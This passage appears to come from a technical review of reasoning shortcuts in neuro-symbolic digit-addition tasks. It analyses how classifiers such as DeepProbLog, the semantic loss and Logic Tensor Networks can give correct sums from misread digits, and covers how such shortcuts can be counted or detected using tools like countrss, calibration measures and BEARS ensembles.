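For a shared classifier, a simple bound makes this warning exact. Two independent errors of the same size are at least as likely to go in the same direction, which makes the sum wrong, as in opposite directions, which cancels them. Cancelled errors can therefore never be more common than wrong sums. Hence

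symbol accuracy ≥ 2 × output accuracy − 1.

The argument also works for equal-digit data when applied to each digit separately, provided the images of each digit are paired at random. A model with 98 percent of its sums right must read both digits correctly in at least 96 percent of pairs. With 70 percent of sums right, this minimum falls to 40 percent, and with 50 percent or fewer it falls to zero. All of the class averages above are consistent with this limit.

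Exclusive-or shows the opposite pattern. In *Neuro-symbolic Weak Supervision*, Upreti and Belle (2025) trained one classifier to read both digits of a pair, each from 0 to 9, using the exclusive-or of their binary forms as the label. In all 20 runs, the predicted digits gave the right exclusive-or for about 95 percent of test pairs, but the network read more than 90 percent of individual digits correctly in only about half of the runs. In the rest, it read almost none correctly.

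The rule explains why the runs split this way. If the network flips the last bit of every digit, it swaps 0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on up to 8 with 9. The flips in the two digits cancel, so every answer stays the same. With all pairs in the data, this is the only wrong reading that fits, because flipping any other bit of every digit would turn some of them into numbers above 9. The network therefore has two perfect solutions and seems to reach one or the other by chance. Upreti and Belle consider a relabelling of this kind a consistent explanation, but they did not check the confusion matrix of each run. Answer scores cannot separate the good runs from the bad ones here, though they do show when a model is stuck on addition.

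### Rules that make some digits harder to learn

Even when training doesn't get stuck, it may learn some digits much less well than others. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2024) call such differences learning imbalances in *On Characterizing and Mitigating Imbalances in Multi-Instance Partial Label Learning*. Researchers usually attribute them to rare classes in the data. Marconato and colleagues stress that the rule can cause them even when every digit is equally common.

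The standard example replaces the sum with the maximum of the two digits. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 gives a wrong answer only when both digits are 0, which is one pair in 100, because the maximum of any other pair is already at least 1. A network that reads every 9 as an 8 gets all 19 pairs containing a 9 wrong. Training therefore penalizes misread 9s far more than misread 0s. Addition has no such bias, because a network that always misreads one digit and reads the rest correctly gets 19 pairs wrong whichever digit it is.

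Wang and colleagues calculated the worst error rate each digit could have for a given share of wrong answers. When all digits are equally common, this worst-case rate rises fastest for 0 and slowest for 9 as the share of wrong answers grows, and 0 was the hardest digit for a trained model to learn. The order depends on the data as well as the rule. If the ten possible maxima are equally common instead, a tenth of all pairs must be two 0s, so about 32 percent of the digits have to be 0s. By the same calculation, 0 then becomes the easiest digit.

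Their remedy first estimates how common each digit is from the answers alone. If a tenth of the maxima of two digits are 0, for instance, the share of 0s must be the square root of 0.1. It then assigns provisional labels to whole batches of images, choosing labels that fit the answers, stay close to the network's guesses, and match the estimated digit frequencies. Wang and colleagues tested this on the maximum of three, four and five digits, with 3,000 training examples and three runs per setting. The baseline used the semantic loss, and accuracies are in percent.

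| Digits per example | Expected examples with maximum 0 | Accuracy, baseline | Accuracy, matched frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 84.2 ± 11.9 | 96.1 ± 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 73.8 ± 2.4 | 78.3 ± 4.8 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 59.9 ± 5.6 | 59.9 ± 6.6 |

The second column follows from the rule, because the maximum is 0 only if every digit is 0. With three digits, there are a few examples with a maximum of 0, and matching the frequencies raised the mean accuracy by 12 points. There are almost certainly no such examples with five digits, and matching the frequencies made no difference. The rule may not be the only cause of the low scores, because Wang and colleagues saved computation by using only some of the digit combinations that could produce each maximum.

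In multiplication, any pair that contains a 0 has the product 0, so a network that reads the 0 correctly can misread the other digit and still get the right answer. Xu trained ten models on each of several arithmetic tasks and found 94 test cases with misread digits and a right answer, all with the product 0. These cases averaged 9.4 per run, about 50% more than the 6.2 that independent errors at the same digit accuracy would produce, so chance misreadings alone do not explain them. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 took the role of 0, all such errors occurred in pairs that contained a 7.

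### How often current methods get stuck

Recent papers on adding two single digits report no runs like the stuck ones above. Xu's ten models read both digits correctly in 96.8 percent of pairs on average. If even one had read no pairs correctly, the average could not have exceeded 90 percent. Upreti and Belle made the task harder by giving each training pair three candidate sums, only one of them correct. Over 20 runs with 2,000 training pairs each, the network read 97.8 percent of single digits correctly, and its digits added up to the right sum in 95.6 percent of pairs. The second figure is almost exactly 0.978 × 0.978, so hardly any errors cancelled. The standard deviation between runs was one percentage point, too small for any run to have ended near half.

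In a separate test, Upreti and Belle replaced some of the true training sums with wrong ones. With up to half of the sums wrong, the predicted digits still gave the right sum for more than 85 percent of test pairs. Performance collapsed when the share of wrong sums rose from 50 to 70 percent.

*Π-NeSy* (2025), which replaces probabilities with degrees of possibility, trained on only 1,250 pairs. Its two versions averaged 93.5 and 93.9 percent of sums correct over ten runs each, with standard deviations of 2.9 and 2.6 points. No run can have stuck near 50 percent, because even one would have made the standard deviation several times larger.

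None of the 50 runs in these papers got stuck, which is encouraging but not conclusive. If 6 percent of runs got stuck, as with MULTIPLE, all 50 would still succeed about 4.5 percent of the time. The methods, networks and settings also differ, so the results don't give a common failure rate.

Training is less dependable for longer numbers. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that all ten of its addition runs got past an early phase within 100 epochs but needed more time to converge. A slow run can therefore look stuck if training stops early. The half-right models in Bembenek and Murray's experiments were probably stuck rather than slow, even though they trained for only 15 epochs, because the pushes calculated above lead away from the true digits.

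Jiao and colleagues compared two ways of training DeepProofLog on the same task. One calculates the probability of the sum exactly, and the other learns from sampled digits that fit the sum. For four-digit numbers, the exact version got 94.0 percent of sums right and the sampling version got 93.5 percent. For 100-digit numbers, the exact version got 37.8 percent right, while the sampling version got 0.0 percent in all five runs. They write that the sampling version settled on a suboptimal solution because there were so many combinations to search.

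That zero is weak evidence of how well the network read single digits. If errors are independent, even a network that reads 95 percent of digits correctly would get all 200 digits of two such numbers right only about once in 28,000 attempts.

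## What happens when some digit pairs are missing from training?

When some digit pairs are missing from training, a model can get every training sum right and still misread digits. A model stuck in a local optimum is easier to detect because it gets many training sums wrong. Even a shared classifier can misread digits this way, although it has no such shortcuts when the training data contain all 100 pairs. For small datasets, one can find by hand every way of reading the digits that gets all the training sums right, work out how each would do on unseen pairs, and compare the results with trained models.

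### Four sums, three readings

Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts*, use a dataset called MNIST-Half. It contains images of the digits 0 to 4 in only four combinations:

0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6.

Write r(d) for the classifier's reading of the digit d. The first sum requires r(0) + r(0) = 0, so r(0) = 0, and the second then gives r(1) = 1. (The paper states that the data determine only the 0, but they determine the 1 as well.) The other two sums have three unknowns:

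r(3) = 5 − r(2) and r(4) = 6 − r(2).

Choosing r(2) therefore determines r(3) and r(4). If the network can output only 0 to 4, r(2) must be at least 2, since otherwise r(4) would exceed 4. That leaves three perfect readings, of which the correct one has r(2) = 2. In the second, the network reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3. In the third, it reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1 and 4 as 2. A network that can output all ten digits has six perfect readings, because r(2) can then be anything from 0 to 5.

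Ignoring order, the five digits form 15 pairs, and 11 of them never occur in training. The two wrong readings give these answers:

| Unseen pair | Correct sum | If 2, 3, 4 are read as 3, 2, 3 | If 2, 3, 4 are read as 4, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 0 + 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 + 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 + 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 + 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 + 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 + 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 + 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
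| 3 + 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 + 4 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 + 4 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

Both get only 1 + 1 right, so a model with a perfect training score would score about 9 percent on unseen pairs if those pairs were equally common.

### Even digits and odd digits

The even-digit task from *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* has four equations in five unknowns: 0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12. Starting from the reading of the 8,

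- r(4) = 12 − r(8)
- r(2) = 10 − r(8)
- r(6) = 10 − r(4) = r(8) − 2
- r(0) = 6 − r(6) = 8 − r(8)

Since r(4) cannot exceed 9, r(8) is at least 3. Since r(0) cannot be negative, r(8) is at most 8. This gives six perfect readings:

| 0 read as | 2 read as | 4 read as | 6 read as | 8 read as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
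| 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 3 |

The last row is the shortcut that DeepProbLog often learned, starting from the resemblance between a 4 and a 9.

MNIST-EvenOdd also includes four sums of odd digits: 1 + 5 = 6, 3 + 7 = 10, 1 + 9 = 10 and 3 + 9 = 12. The same method gives six readings for the odd digits. No training pair mixes even and odd digits, so any even reading can go with any odd one, and 36 combinations fit the training sums perfectly. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato and colleagues count seven readings each for the even and odd digits, or 49 combinations. Their count excludes reading 8 as 3, which is the shortcut in the last row. It includes reading 8 as 2, which would require reading 4 as 10, and reading 8 as 9, which would require reading 0 as −1.

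Each wrong even reading raises 0, 2 and 4 by some amount k and lowers 6 and 8 by k. Each wrong odd reading raises 1 and 3 by some amount m and lowers 5, 7 and 9 by m. When a test pair mixes an even digit with an odd one, the errors cancel only if k = m and one digit is raised while the other is lowered. If k and m differ, every mixed sum is wrong, even when the model reads all the even digits or all the odd digits correctly.

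If k and m are equal but not zero, the model adds 13 of the 25 mixed pairs correctly. For example, with k = m = 5 it swaps 0 with 5, 1 with 6, 2 with 7, 3 with 8 and 4 with 9. It misreads every digit but still gets about half of the unseen mixed sums right.

### Which pairs settle the digits

The general rule can be seen in a graph where each digit is a point and a line joins any two digits that occur together in training. When a model gets a pair's sum right, its errors on the two digits are equal and opposite, so the error alternates between +k and −k along a chain of such pairs. If the chain returns to its starting digit after an odd number of steps, k must equal −k, so k is zero and the model reads every digit connected to the chain correctly.

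A pair of equal digits is the shortest such loop, a line from a digit to itself. The pairs 1 + 2, 2 + 3 and 1 + 3 form another. If a connected group of digits has no odd loop, some of its digits can shift up and the rest down by the same amount, until one reaches 0 or 9.

In MNIST-Half, the pair 0 + 0 determines the values of 0 and 1, but the training pairs that link 2, 3 and 4 form no loop. The even digits form a single chain, 0–6–4–8–2, which also has no loop.

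The rule also explains why both 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 were needed to remove all the wrong readings of 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Adding only 5 + 5 = 10 fixes the readings of the 5 and the 4 but leaves six possible readings of the 3 and the 2. Adding only 5 + 3 = 8 links the four digits into one chain, which also has six possible readings.

The number of digit pairs in training is a poor guide to whether a model must read every digit correctly to get the sums right. Nine pairs can be enough if they combine the 5 with each of the other nine digits. A model that read the 5 too high would have to read the 0 as a negative number to get their sum right, and one that read the 5 too low would have to read the 9 as more than 9.

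On the other hand, a training set can contain all ten digits and 66 of the 100 ordered pairs without determining how two of the digits must be read. Suppose 4 and 7 occur only with each other, while the other eight digits occur in every combination. Then any of the eight pairs of readings for 4 and 7 that add up to 11 fits the training data. This training set still contains every sum from 0 to 18, since the other eight digits can produce all of them.

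Covering all sums from 0 to 18 in training is therefore not enough to rule out every shortcut except those that exchange the two digits. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* states that it is enough, and that reading the images separately removes the remaining shortcuts. Both claims are true if the training set contains every digit pair.

The suite, rsbench, includes MNIST-Half and MNIST-EvenOdd. A third arithmetic task, MNMath, requires the results of several equations at once, and researchers can use its generator to choose the equations and hold back combinations for testing. In one example, the images show 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first equation adds twice the first digit to the second, giving 6, and the other adds the last two digits, giving 7. If the same classifier reads every image, the first equation requires 3 × r(2) = 6, so the classifier must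 read 2 correctly. The second requires only r(3) + r(4) = 7, which allows eight pairs of readings, including one that swaps the 3 and the 4.

### Trained models on MNIST-EvenOdd

MNIST-EvenOdd has 6,720 training pairs, but they cover only 16 of the 100 ordered digit combinations. The table gives scores for methods without any remedy for shortcuts. The 2023 figures come from Marconato and colleagues and the 2024 figures from the rsbench paper, both with ten runs per method. The 2025 figures come from *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) and cover only the digits. All figures are average F1 scores from 0 to 100 with standard deviations, with each digit scored separately. The sums are of the same kinds as in training.

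| Year | Method | Sums | Single digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | DeepProbLog | 85.1 ± 4.6 | 0.1 ± 0.1 |
| 2023 | Semantic loss | 99.3 ± 0.2 | 0.2 ± 0.1 |
| 2023 | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 ± 0.2 | 0.3 ± 0.1 |
| 2024 | DeepProbLog | 94 ± 4 | 6 ± 8 |
| 2024 | Logic Tensor Networks | 66 ± 10 | 5 ± 6 |
| 2025 | DeepProbLog | – | 4 ± 5 |
| 2025 | Semantic loss | – | 4 ± 4 |
| 2025 | Logic Tensor Networks | – | 5 ± 4 |
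| 2025 | CCN+, which builds the rules into its outputs | – | 1 ± 3 |

The 2025 models' accuracy on single digits was between 3 and 13 percent. The clearest case of correct sums from misread digits is the semantic loss in 2023, which produced nearly perfect sums but almost no correct digits. A model that read either the even or the odd digits correctly would have a digit score of roughly a third or more, so all ten runs must have misread both groups.

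The models also tended to merge digits. Each of the 36 perfect readings uses at least three symbols. One that uses only three reads the even digits 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 2, 4, 6, 4 and 6, and the odd digits 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 as 4, 6, 2, 4 and 6. Collapse, the share of unused symbols, can therefore be at most 0.7 for a perfect reading. DeepProbLog's average collapse was 0.61 in the 2024 experiments and 0.67 in the 2025 ones, so it typically used three or four symbols.

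Some low digit scores in the table are not due to a shortcut. Logic Tensor Networks averaged a collapse of 0.79 in 2025, which is above the maximum for a perfect reading, so at least some of those runs got training sums wrong. Their score of 66 on sums in 2024 also suggests incomplete learning.

Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) tested unseen pairs in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*. They trained on pairs of two even or two odd digits and tested on pairs with one of each, with ten runs per method. One baseline, soft grounding, stores one digit pair for each training example and revises it at random, much like Bembenek and Murray's RANDOM. The other stores several candidate pairs.

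| Baseline | Single digits correct | Unseen sums correct |
|---|---|---|
| One stored pair | 27.3% ± 11.5 | 5.1% ± 4.7 |
| Several stored pairs | 26.6% ± 10.6 | 4.0% ± 4.8 |

If all mixed pairs were equally common, a model that always answered 9 would get 20 percent of them right, which is better than either baseline did.

Galván-López and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut, but the digit scores only partly fit that description. A reading that fits the training sums perfectly gets each family either entirely right or entirely wrong, so its digit accuracy on mixed pairs is 0, 50 or 100 percent, apart from ordinary noise. If each run scored near one of those values, the average could be 27 percent, but the standard deviation would be about 25 points, not 11. Some runs must therefore have fitted the training sums imperfectly.

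### Trained models on smaller sets of sums

Marconato and colleagues' results on MNIST-Half are close to what the hand calculation predicts. They trained DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks five times each. On digit pairs seen in training, all three methods got at least 90 percent of sums right but read only about 43 percent of digits correctly. On unseen pairs, they got almost no sums right but still read about 40 percent of digits correctly. If the pairs in each group were equally common, a model that reads only 0s and 1s correctly would get half of the digits right in the four training pairs and 36 percent in the 11 unseen ones.

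In the trained models, digit accuracy fell only slightly on digit pairs missing from training, but sum accuracy fell sharply. The models still misread the same digits, but their errors no longer cancelled out in the sum.

In a still smaller task, MNIST-AddMul, only two ways of reading the digits get every sum right when the model learns from the sums alone. The sums are 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 and 1 + 3 = 4. The first sum allows the model to read 0 and 1 correctly or to swap them. If it swaps them, it must read 2 as 1 and 3 as 4 to get the other sums right, so it misreads all four digits.

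Over ten runs, Marconato and colleagues found that the semantic loss scored 99.5 ± 0.2 on these sums and 0.0 ± 0.1 on the digits, so it evidently learned the wrong reading every time. If the two readings were equally likely, the chance of this would be about one in a thousand. Having only one wrong reading to avoid therefore did not prevent the error. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks also scored 0.0 on the digits, but they scored only 68.1 and 67.4 on the sums, so they had not fitted the data.

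### Adding the missing pairs

Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, trained several methods on MNIST-Half and then added digit pairs to the training set. The first added pair, 0 + 2 = 2, leaves only the correct reading of the digits, because it determines the value of the 2 and therefore the values of the 3 and the 4. The later pairs provide more evidence for the same reading.

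The table gives the percentage of single digits read correctly, averaged over ten runs. The paper does not report how much the runs varied. One version of NeurASP lists the permitted digit pairs, and the other uses a general addition rule.

| Training sums | NeurASP, listed pairs | NeurASP, addition rule | Logic Tensor Networks | Semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four | 41.1 | 41.0 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
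| Plus 0 + 2 | 97.4 | 41.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| Plus 0 + 2 and 0 + 3 | 91.7 | 91.5 | 19.1 | 19.4 |
| Plus 0 + 2 and 0 + 4 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 19.1 | 23.2 |
| Plus all three | 99.3 | 99.5 | 19.1 | 27.1 |

In the MNIST test set, 0s and 1s make up 41.2 percent of the images of 0 to 4. NeurASP's scores on the original four sums are what a model would get if it read those two digits correctly and always misread the other three. Probably none of its ten runs learned to read all five digits correctly, since one such run would have raised the average to about 47 percent.

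The four sums do not initially favour the correct reading. Suppose an untrained network assigns equal probability to the digits 0 to 4. An image of a 2 appears in pairs with the sum 5, which allows it to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and in pairs with the sum 6, which allows 2, 3 or 4. The labels therefore favour 2, 3 and 4 equally. The new sum, 0 + 2 = 2, allows only 0, 1 or 2, so the labels now favour the correct digit.

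The two methods on the right of the table have a different problem. Any reading that fits the original four sums gets the 0s and 1s right, so its digit accuracy is at least about 41 percent. A network that read every image as 0, or every image as 4, would score 19.1 percent. Definite digits with this score can't produce all the training sums, although Takemura and Inoue attribute these results to shortcuts that satisfy the constraints. After the first addition no wrong reading fits, so every remaining low score means that training failed.

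The table reports percentages, but the figures for two other methods, DeepProbLog and DeepStochLog, are probably fractions. DeepProbLog has 0.2 in every row, and DeepStochLog rises from 0.4 to 0.9 and then 1.0. Takemura and Inoue treat these values as accuracies below 2 percent and conclude that neither method benefits from the added pairs. But DeepStochLog's values match those of NeurASP with the addition rule at every step when NeurASP's are divided by 100 and rounded. If the figures are fractions, DeepStochLog learned all five digits once it had enough data, while DeepProbLog stayed at about 20 percent.

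### Are these datasets built to fail?

A critic could object that the designers of these datasets decided the outcome in advance. The rsbench paper says that MNIST-Half and MNIST-EvenOdd guarantee shortcuts, and Takemura and Inoue describe the low scores on the original MNIST-Half as intentional. The sums don't distinguish the correct reading from the wrong ones, so a low digit score is weak evidence that one method is worse than another.

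The equations leave open whether training favours the true digits anyway, and the experiments test this. It might, for instance, if a network keeps the digits apart because each has its own shape. The runs on MNIST-AddMul and MNIST-Half are evidence against this, and DeepProbLog's high collapse shows that it often merged different shapes. However, all three datasets are extremely sparse, so they don't show how often training goes wrong when most pairs are present and only two digits, such as the 4 and the 7 above, remain undetermined.

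Results on real road scenes only partly answer the objection. The dashcam dataset BDD-OIA wasn't built to produce shortcuts, and DeepProbLog still predicted its symbols poorly. But the rules of that task would allow shortcuts even if the training data covered every combination, so the poor symbol scores can't be attributed to missing combinations.

### How often real data leave such gaps

The rsbench paper states that training sets are "seldom exhaustive" in practice, but it does not measure how often they leave out combinations or how often the omissions matter.

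Random sampling is unlikely to cause harmful gaps in a task as small as digit addition. If all 100 ordered pairs are equally common, a sample of 300 pairs misses about five of them on average, and only about one in 230 samples of 1,000 pairs would miss any. A few missing pairs would rarely leave a digit's value undetermined, since each digit occurs in many other pairs. Harmful gaps are more likely when the source of the data excludes certain combinations.

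Even systematic exclusions can be harmless. The minutes on a digital clock run from 00 to 59, so 40 of the 100 ordered pairs never occur. But if a shared classifier were trained on the sum of the two digits, only the correct reading of the digits would get every sum right. The display 00 sums to 0, so 0 must be read as 0, and the sums for 01 to 09 then determine the other nine digits.

With more symbols, complete coverage soon becomes impossible. The 21 yes-or-no symbols of BDD-OIA allow 2²¹ = 2,097,152 combinations, but the dataset has only 16,082 training images. Even if every image showed a different combination, the training set would contain less than 1 percent of the possible combinations. This low coverage alone does not show that the missing combinations are harmful, because many cannot occur on a real road, and nine of the 100 digit pairs can be enough to determine all ten digits.

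Finding out requires knowing which digit pairs the training data contain. Before any model is trained, the countrss program in the rsbench suite can count the wrong readings that a training set allows. It works for every task in the suite except BDD-OIA. In digit addition, the sums alone don't show which pairs are present. A label of 10 could come from 5 + 5, which determines how 5 must be read, or from 4 + 6, which determines neither digit by itself. Ignoring order, only the labels 0, 1, 17 and 18 each correspond to a single pair.

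## Can misread digits be detected without digit labels?

Someone who has only images and sums can use a program to check, before training, whether the data allow a shortcut, if they know which digits occur together. It is harder to tell whether a trained model has learned a shortcut, because its sums are correct either way and it usually assigns as much confidence to its wrong digits as to its right ones.

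### Counting the readings a task allows

The countrss program from *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* turns the counting formula into a problem in logic. For example, MNIST-Half has the training sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. Its encoding has one yes-or-no variable for each statement of the form "the classifier reads digit d as s", which makes 5 × 5 = 25 variables. A formula over these variables is true only if every digit has exactly one reading and the readings give all four sums. Each solution of the formula is a perfect reading. The three solutions are the correct reading and two shortcuts.

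Programs called model counters find the number of solutions without trying every combination of yes and no. The countrss program uses an exact counter where it can and an approximate one for more complex tasks. Takemura and colleagues object that countrss first has to generate every possible combination of true symbols, which is about 387 million combinations for a task with 18 three-valued symbols.

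Their own check uses answer set programming, in which the user states rules and a solver lists everything that satisfies them. The program confirms that the intended reading fits the constraints, excludes it, and searches for another. If it finds none, the task has no shortcuts. One alternative is enough to show that shortcuts exist, so a full count is often unnecessary. On the digit tasks, the check took about 0.3 seconds and found two shortcuts for MNIST-Half and 35 for MNIST-EvenOdd, matching a count by hand. On the driving task BDD-OIA, it reached its limit of 10,000 alternatives. Deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large task.

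The check normally considers only one-to-one readings, in which no two digits share a symbol. With that restriction, MNIST-EvenOdd has one shortcut left and MNIST-Half has none. But a real network can merge digits. Both wrong readings of MNIST-Half do this, and one of them maps both 2 and 4 to 3. A finding of no shortcuts under this restriction is therefore reliable only if something prevents the network from merging digits.

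A quicker test would be to swap two symbols at a time and check whether the training answers stay correct. Takemura and colleagues prove that if a task has no shortcuts, every swap breaks at least one answer. They also give an example of a task that has shortcuts even though every swap breaks an answer. It uses the symbols 0, 1 and 2, and counting wraps around from 2 to 0. The reading of 1 must be one more than the reading of 0, and the reading of 2 must be one more than the reading of 1. Swapping any two symbols breaks one of these rules, but reading 0, 1, 2 as 1, 2, 0 or as 2, 0, 1 satisfies both.

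MNIST-EvenOdd provides another counterexample, this time with ordinary addition. Its one-to-one shortcut swaps 0 with 5, 1 with 6, and so on up to 4 with 9, all at once. Any one of these swaps alone gives wrong training sums, so a search through single swaps would miss the shortcut.

Neither program needs labels for individual images, but both need the rule and the combinations of symbols that occur in training. The check by Takemura and colleagues also needs the intended reading, which is obvious for digits. A user who assembled the pairs knows which combinations occur, but one who received a file of images and sums may not. An uncertain user is safer entering only the pairs that certainly occur, because leaving out a real pair removes a constraint and can only raise the count, whereas adding a pair that never occurred can hide a shortcut.

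### Counting the symbols a model uses

The simplest sign of misread digits in a trained model is concept collapse, the share of available symbols that the model never outputs. Researchers usually compute it from a labelled confusion matrix, because a digit missing from the test images would otherwise look like collapse. If all ten digits are known to occur in the images, counting the different symbols the model outputs is enough, and no labels are needed. A model that outputs only four symbols is giving different digits the same symbol, so some of its readings must be wrong.

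A pure swap gives no such sign, because the model still outputs all ten symbols. Symbol frequencies can reveal a swap only if the digits occur at different rates and the user knows those rates.

### Why the model's confidence gives no warning

Most addition models cannot assign lower confidence to the digits their training left undetermined. DeepProbLog and similar systems treat the two readings as independent given the images, so they multiply the two probabilities. Suppose such a model gives some probability to both 2 and 3 for the first image. If it also gives some probability to 3 for the second image, then the sums 5 and 6 both get some probability, and the model no longer fits the label perfectly. The same happens with any other second digit. A model that fits the sums perfectly must therefore give probability 1 to a single reading of each image in every training pair, even when that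 reading is wrong.

*Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) works through the same problem for exclusive-or. The images show a 0 and a 1, and the answer is 1 because the bits differ. The answers cannot distinguish the correct reading from the swapped one, so a shortcut-aware model should give probability 0.5 each to (0, 1) and (1, 0). Each image then has an even chance of being a 0 or a 1. A model that multiplies these chances gives 0.25 to each of the four combinations, including (0, 0) and (1, 1). Such a model therefore cannot represent the uncertainty correctly without its probability for the right answer falling to 0.5.

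Training rewards the answers. If p and q are the probabilities that the first and second images show a 1, the probability that the bits differ is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q,

which reaches 1 only when one of the two is 1 and the other is 0. An earlier paper, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, proves more generally that the usual losses push independent networks towards overconfidence. In the exclusive-or experiment, all 20 runs learned to give the right answers, and 11 of them did so with the bits swapped.

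The expected calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. Researchers group readings by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct readings in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. The error is 0 if the model is 70 percent confident in every reading and right 70 percent of the time, and 1 if it is always certain and always wrong.

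On MNIST-Half, Marconato and colleagues measured a calibration error for digits of 0.69 for DeepProbLog, 0.71 for the semantic loss and 0.70 for Logic Tensor Networks. The errors for the sums were only 0.01 or 0.02, so well-calibrated confidence in the sums doesn't show that confidence in the digits is well calibrated. On unseen digit pairs, the digit errors rose to 0.87 or 0.88. These figures are more useful for comparing methods than as absolute values. The models read about 43 percent of single digits correctly, and a model with that accuracy that was certain of every digit would have an error of 0.57, so the published figures probably don't score digits individually.

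### Letting the two readings depend on each other

A network can express the right uncertainty if it assigns probabilities to whole combinations of symbols instead of to each symbol separately. Van Krieken and colleagues tried a joint network, with one output for each of the four combinations of bits, and an autoregressive network, which reads one bit and then uses it to read the other. Neither change was enough with the usual loss, which is minimized by putting all the probability on any one combination that gives the right answer. They therefore added a loss that favors spreading probability evenly over all such combinations.

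They tested the networks on exclusive-or and on a second rule, which returns 0 only when both bits are 1. That rule has no shortcuts for a shared classifier. All figures are percentages, with the calibration error multiplied by 100.

| Network and loss | Answers right, exclusive-or | Calibration error, exclusive-or | Symbols right, second rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, usual loss | 99.8 | 55.0 | 99.9 |
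| Independent, even spread | 51.5 | 28.7 | 46.3 |
| Joint, usual loss | 99.7 | 45.0 | 69.3 |
| Joint, even spread | 99.7 | 6.6 | 75.7 |
| Autoregressive, usual loss | 99.9 | 55.0 | 99.9 |
| Autoregressive, even spread | 99.9 | 10.2 | 88.8 |

The independent network stopped giving correct sums when the loss rewarded an even spread, as the calculation predicts. The other two networks still gave correct sums and became much better calibrated.

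The last column shows the drawback. Faronius and Dos Martires had argued earlier in 2025, based on tests with the second rule, that independence is not a problem in practice. Van Krieken and colleagues reply that a task without shortcuts cannot reveal the problem. But their own results support part of the objection. With the usual loss, on a task where the data determined the symbols, the independent network read nearly all of them correctly, while the joint network read only 69.3 percent correctly. Rewarding an even spread on the same task lowered the autoregressive network's symbol accuracy from 99.9 to 88.8 percent.

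### Training several models and comparing them

Another approach trains several copies of the unmodified network from different random starting points. If two copies read the same clear image as different digits, we know even without a label that at least one is wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the copies are right, because they may all have learned the same wrong reading.

How often this happens depends on the task. If each copy had an even chance of learning the correct or the swapped reading of exclusive-or, five copies would all agree one time in 16, and half of those times they would all be wrong. Other tasks bias every copy toward the same reading. On the three sums of MNIST-AddMul, models trained with the semantic loss learned the wrong reading in all ten runs, so comparing them would not have revealed the error.

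Results on MNIST-Half were similar. Marconato and colleagues tested deep ensembles, which average several networks trained to differ without regard to the rule. With Logic Tensor Networks, the calibration error was 0.70 for a single model and 0.69 for the ensemble, so the ensemble's members must have agreed on most of their wrong readings. With DeepProbLog, the error fell only from 0.69 to 0.64.

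Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, show that an ensemble's calibration can depend heavily on chance. Their models classified each of two digits as odd or even, but were trained only on the exclusive-or of the two classifications. Eleven of 20 models learned to swap odd and even. The researchers split the 20 into two ensembles of ten. The ensemble that happened to contain five models of each kind had a calibration error of 0.005, while the other's was 0.589.

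The second figure exaggerates the difference. That ensemble had six swapped models and four correct ones, so its average reading was wrong nearly every time with a confidence of about 0.6, which makes the calibration error about 0.6 as well. But a person looking at the ten readings would have seen the six-to-four split and known something was wrong.

### BEARS: an ensemble trained to disagree

BEARS, by Marconato and colleagues, deliberately looks for conflicting readings. It trains its members one after another, and each new member tries to maximize

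fit to the training sums + γ₁ × difference from the ensemble + γ₂ × its own uncertainty.

The middle term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the new member's digit probabilities with the average over all members so far. The weights γ₁ and γ₂ set how much disagreement and uncertainty count relative to fit. Finally, BEARS averages the members' probabilities for whole combinations of digits.

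On MNIST-Half, an ideal ensemble would contain one member for each of the three perfect readings. Given images of a 2 and a 3, these members would answer (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1). Averaging their answers gives each pair a probability of one third. All three pairs add up to 5, so the sum remains certain even though the digits are uncertain. Averaging the probabilities for each digit separately and then multiplying them would instead put only a third of the probability on pairs that add up to 5.

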